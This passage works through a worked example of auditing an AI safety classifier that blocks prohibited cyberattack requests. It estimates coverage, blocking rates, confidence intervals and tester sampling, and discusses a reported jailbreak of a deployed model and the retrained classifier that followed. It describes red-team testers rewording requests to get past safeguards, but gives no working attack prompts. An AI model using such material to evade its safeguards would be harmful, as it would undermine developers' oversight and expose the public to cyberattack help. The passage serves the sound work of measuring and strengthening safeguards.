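The auditor hires 40 testers and gives each ten prohibited requests that the assistant answers when the classifier is off. Each request is one test. A tester may reword the request up to ten times, and the classifier passes the test only if it blocks every attempt. It passes 320 of the 400 tests, or 80%.

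The 98% in the file could be accurate despite this result. If each attempt had an independent 98% chance of being blocked, the classifier would block all ten attempts about 82% of the time. Testers who learn from each refusal could account for the rest of the gap. OpenAI applies a similar rule when it tests Astra's own refusals. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's attempts.

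The reduction is the share of requests covered multiplied by the share blocked:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or 68%

That leaves 256 answers a month, more than three times the number allowed. The uncovered route accounts for 120 of them, and the classifier misses the other 136.

The true number may be higher, because people who want prohibited help have a reason to look for the unprotected route. If only 60% of prohibited requests pass through the classifier, the reduction is 0.60 × 0.80 = 48%, which leaves 416 answers. That would require prohibited requests to be nearly four times as common, relative to traffic, on the old API as on the other routes. The auditor can check this by labelling a random sample of requests from each route.

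### Repairs and a second test

The developer connects the old API and retrains the classifier. The auditor again labels samples from all the routes and estimates that 99% of prohibited requests now reach the classifier. In 400 new tests, it blocks 93%. The reduction is 0.99 × 0.93 = 92%, which leaves about 63 answers.

That is below 80, but the margin is small enough for chance to matter. For a blocking rate b measured in n tests, the lower end of the usual 95% interval is approximately

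b − 1.96 × √(b(1 − b)/n)

With 400 tests, this gives 90.5%. Multiplying by the 99% coverage gives a reduction of 89.6%, which would leave 83 answers. The evidence therefore doesn't yet support the claim, although the claim may well be true.

If the classifier blocks 93% of requests, the auditor would need about 570 tests to support the claim. The auditor plans a separate round of 1,000 tests rather than adding to the first 400. The classifier again blocks 93%, and the lower end of the interval is now 91.4%. At that rate, 76 answers would remain, which supports the claim.

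The 1,000 tests also need to come from enough people. Testers have favourite tricks, so one person's results tend to resemble each other. With a fairly small correlation of 0.02 between results from the same tester, 40 people doing 25 tests each would leave 79 answers at the lower end of the interval, which is only just enough. Ten people doing 100 tests each would leave 85, so the claim would still lack support.

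The second round has to include new tricks as well as the old ones. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That is good evidence about that technique, but it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks prohibited requests in general. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. If the developer in this example had the same problem, customers would complain and the developer might loosen its classifier, so the auditor records the setting used in the tests.

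### What three audits would have concluded

A document audit would rely on the 98% figure in the file. An installation audit would also check which routes the classifier covers, but would still use that figure. An effectiveness audit would replace it with the results of its own tests.

| Audit | Before the repairs | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Claim met, 16 answers | Claim met, 16 answers |
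| Installation | Claim not met, 134 answers | Claim met, 24 answers |
| Effectiveness | Claim not met, 256 answers and possibly 416 | About 63 answers; claim unsupported after 400 tests, supported after 1,000 |

The document audit has the same result both times, even though the estimated number of answers fell by three-quarters. The installation audit would have found the most urgent problem at a fairly low cost. But if the developer had connected the old API without retraining the classifier, an installation audit would have passed the safeguard even though the assistant would still have answered about 166 prohibited requests a month.

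### Is the risk lower?

The assistant now gives less prohibited help. Whether this makes cyberattacks less likely or less harmful depends on three things that the auditor hasn't measured.

The testers may not resemble real attackers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving red teams extra advantages, because a real attacker may put in much more effort. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying testers large sums for success and making sure they own no shares in the developer. These precautions don't guarantee that the testers will be as capable as real attackers. Suppose a tenth of the prohibited requests come from people skilled enough to get past the classifier half the time. If it blocks 93% of the rest, the assistant would answer about 97 prohibited requests a month, and the claim would be false.

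Customers whose requests the classifier blocks may also turn to another company's model. If half of the blocked requests get an equally useful answer there, about 430 of the original 800 still succeed. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor, but other researchers can repeat this kind of comparison.

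Finally, nobody knows how much harm each answer causes. One factor in Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks is how much an answer helps an attacker beyond what existing tools offer. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021 would have been rated severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same answer today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The 63 remaining answers could all be similarly harmless. But if skilled attackers are better at getting past the classifier, those 63 could do more harm than the 737 it stopped would have.

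*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that relating the difficulty of a jailbreak to overall risk needs more research. The auditor should therefore ask the developer to replace "low" in the register with the estimated number of answers and note that the harm per answer is unknown.

### The opinion

After the second round, the auditor could write:

> The evidence supports the claim that the classifier prevents at least 90% of the answers the model would otherwise give to prohibited cyberattack requests. The best estimate is 92%, which leaves about 63 answers a month instead of 800. This estimate is based on 1,000 tests by 40 testers, who could reword each request up to ten times, and on 99% of prohibited requests passing through the classifier. The tests did not cover attacks split across conversations or accounts. The auditor reaches no conclusion on whether the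 classifier reduces the number or severity of cyberattacks. This opinion lapses after three months, or earlier if the developer changes the model or the classifier's settings, or if less than 98.5% of prohibited requests pass through the classifier.
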